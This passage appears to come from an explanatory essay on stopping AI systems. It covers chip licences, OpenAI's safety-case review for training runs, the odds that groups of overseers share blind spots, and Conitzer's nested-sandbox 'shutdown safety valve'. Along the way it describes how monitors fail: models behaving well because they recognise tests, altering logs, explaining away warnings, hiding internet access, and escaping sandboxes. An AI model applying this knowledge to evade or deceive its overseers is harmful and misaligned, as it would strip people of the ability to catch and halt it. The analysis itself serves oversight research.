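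The chip licences are mainly meant to stop thieves and smugglers from using chips in bulk, but Petrie also considers a case where a laboratory discovers that a common way of building AI produces power-seeking systems. Authorities could then withhold licences without finding each system or understanding its plans, but this would also stop everyone else's work on the same chips. Petrie does not settle who should decide, but the candidates include regulators and countries that have signed an international agreement.

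They would also need to choose how long a licence should last. Petrie suggests days, so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection before chips run out of allowance, and proposes using satellites or couriers to deliver licences in an emergency. But a chip with three days of allowance left can run for three days after the authorities refuse to renew its licence. A shorter licence would stop chips sooner, but it would also turn a brief network failure into a shutdown, which would be dangerous if the chips were doing something like holding a train's brakes on. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a gentler version, in which a chip without a valid licence may keep running at reduced capacity.

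OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the same principle to training. OpenAI said developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced models). Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

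If developers follow this rule, a run continues only if someone can defend it. This is the stricter of the two restart rules considered earlier, the one under which a pause was worthwhile even with a small chance of learning the truth.

Somebody still has to judge the safety case. In the procedure 卜 describes, a member of another team looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent that the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, every affected run should be paused under a plan prepared in advance.

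The dissent could help a reviewer who can't follow the technical argument, because she may still notice that the training team hasn't answered a question. She also has time to ask another expert, which she wouldn't have when deciding whether to press a stop button. But a case can be persuasive and wrong, particularly if its evidence comes from a model that behaves well because it recognises tests. thezvi thinks the proposals would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried them out fully, but would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He worries that they rely on a list of individual risks, which can omit the one that matters.

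A safety case also applies only to deployment "in a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) put it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A good argument that a model is safe to train in a sealed computer cluster does little to show that it is safe to give the model a company's email accounts. The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. By November, OpenAI required a further safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before its public release.

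### More people with a button

A group of poor observers can be much better than one. Suppose ten people watch a system, and each notices a given danger with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If each also raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless tasks, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given harmless task is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

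The table shows what this is worth in the two batches of a thousand tasks, assuming observers are as likely to notice a small harm as a large one.

| Who can stop a task | Harm stopped | Good tasks stopped | Residual value, first batch | Residual value, more dangerous batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One observer | 20% | 2% | 17% | 0 |
| Any one of ten | 89% | 18% | 62% | 56% |
| Any two of ten, acting together | 62% | 1.6% | 60% | 9% |
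| Any one of ten, with a shared blind spot | 50% | 18% | 23% | 0 |

In the first batch, requiring two people to agree before stopping a task works almost as well as letting anyone stop it alone, and it interrupts far less work. In the more dangerous batch, letting anyone stop a task alone works much better. So whoever sets the rule needs some idea of how dangerous the system is, even if the observers don't.

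The last row assumes that the observers are not independent, because half of all dangers are invisible to everyone. Each observer notices any other danger with probability 0.4. Each still catches 20% overall, so testing them one at a time would show no difference. But the ten together miss about 50% of the harm instead of 11%, and an eleventh would barely help. They raise as many false alarms as before.

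Observers could easily share a blind spot like this. They may have had the same training, use the same monitoring software, or rely on logs that the system can alter. If the system can explain away a warning sign to one of them, the same explanation may satisfy the rest. People may also leave it to each other to press the button, as the passers-by at Davis station perhaps left it to each other to act. If being in a group of ten halved each person's chance of acting on a danger, from 20% to 10%, the group would miss 35% of dangers even if its members acted independently.

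Petrie deals with a similar problem in hardware by putting several designs of security block on each chip, so that one flaw can't defeat them all. Overseers can also differ, for instance if one reads the model's reasoning, another watches network traffic and a third takes calls from customers. OpenAI's September guidelines give vetoes to a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that vetoes aren't confined to one level of management.

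Outsiders are less likely to share the company's assumptions or its interest in continuing. In September Dario Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and Perez notes that Altman committed OpenAI to this. An evaluator who can see a danger but can't halt the system has to persuade someone else to do it. OpenAI's guidelines give auditors enough access to check a safety case, but give the vetoes to company leaders. Perez wants the law to guarantee evaluators and supervising authorities access to the evidence a stop must be based on.

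Courts can also give outsiders some power to stop a system. In late September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until a third party had approved its safeguards. He is unlikely to share many blind spots with OpenAI's engineers, but he may raise more false alarms. thezvi thinks Uthmeier conflated several problems.

### Systems that try to switch themselves off

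Vincent Conitzer's proposal, "shutdown safety valves", leaves it to the AI system to halt itself. Developers give the system its own shutdown as its main goal and useful work as its second. Conitzer observes that the usual approach, in which an AI lets people turn it off, requires people who can judge when to do so and who then act. His proposal is meant to work even if they notice nothing.

A system rewarded for shutting down may never do any work, as Carey found, so Conitzer makes the button hard to reach. The system runs inside two nested sandboxes (sealed computing environments). The outer one is as strong as developers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, and the button is just outside it. A system that can't escape the inner sandbox does the useful work, since that is the best it can achieve. A more capable system escapes, presses the button and stops, much as a safety valve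 opens when the pressure in a boiler gets too high.

The system has to be able to escape the inner sandbox by using any ability that would worry the designers. If they worry about unrestricted internet access, they can set up a public website and shut the system down as soon as it visits. If they worry about manipulation, they can add puzzles about what people think and feel that are easier than manipulating a real person. OpenAI also halts a model that reaches the internet, but a model with other goals has a reason to hide this, whereas Conitzer's system would aim to trigger the shutdown.

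He offers an informal proof that developers who used this method would never create a dangerous AI. It describes each system by a list of scores for its abilities. For every dangerous list of scores, there must be a lower one for which four assumptions hold:

1. Any system with at least those lower scores can break out of the inner sandbox.
2. Developers will try, and finish evaluating, a system with scores between the lower list and the dangerous one before they try anything stronger.
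3. That system will immediately break out and press the button.
4. Developers will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

Suppose developers created a dangerous system. The second assumption implies that they tested a weaker one first. The first and third imply that the weaker system broke out and switched itself off, and the fourth implies that they then built nothing stronger. They therefore could not have created the dangerous system, which contradicts the supposition.

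Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong". The first requires designers to foresee every dangerous ability, which brings back much of the need for judgement. A system that can manipulate people through an ordinary chat window but can't solve the puzzles stays inside and remains dangerous. The second assumption rules out sudden large jumps in ability. Designers who overlook one dangerous ability may still be lucky, because another that they did foresee may develop first and trip the wire.

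The third assumption depends on giving the system exactly the right goal. A system whose only goal was to be off might blow up the world to make sure of it, or first create other AIs to confirm that it was off. If it couldn't yet reach the button, it might gather power to do so. Conitzer would therefore tell the system to shut down quickly and with little effect on anything else. Today's language models might still delay shutting down if their training or earlier instructions had led them to complete every task.

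Another risk is that a powerful system might work for years before it found a way out, by which time people could depend on it completely. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that a system either solves at once or never solves.

One attraction of the scheme for overseers who understand little is that anyone can see when a system has switched itself off. Under the fourth assumption, they wouldn't have to work out why, but they would have to stop building stronger systems indefinitely, even though the one that stopped may have been about to earn its owner a great deal of money. A pause like OpenAI's in September would satisfy that assumption for only eleven days. If developers instead strengthened the inner sandbox after every shutdown, they could end up with a system that was capable of serious harm but still unable to reach its button.
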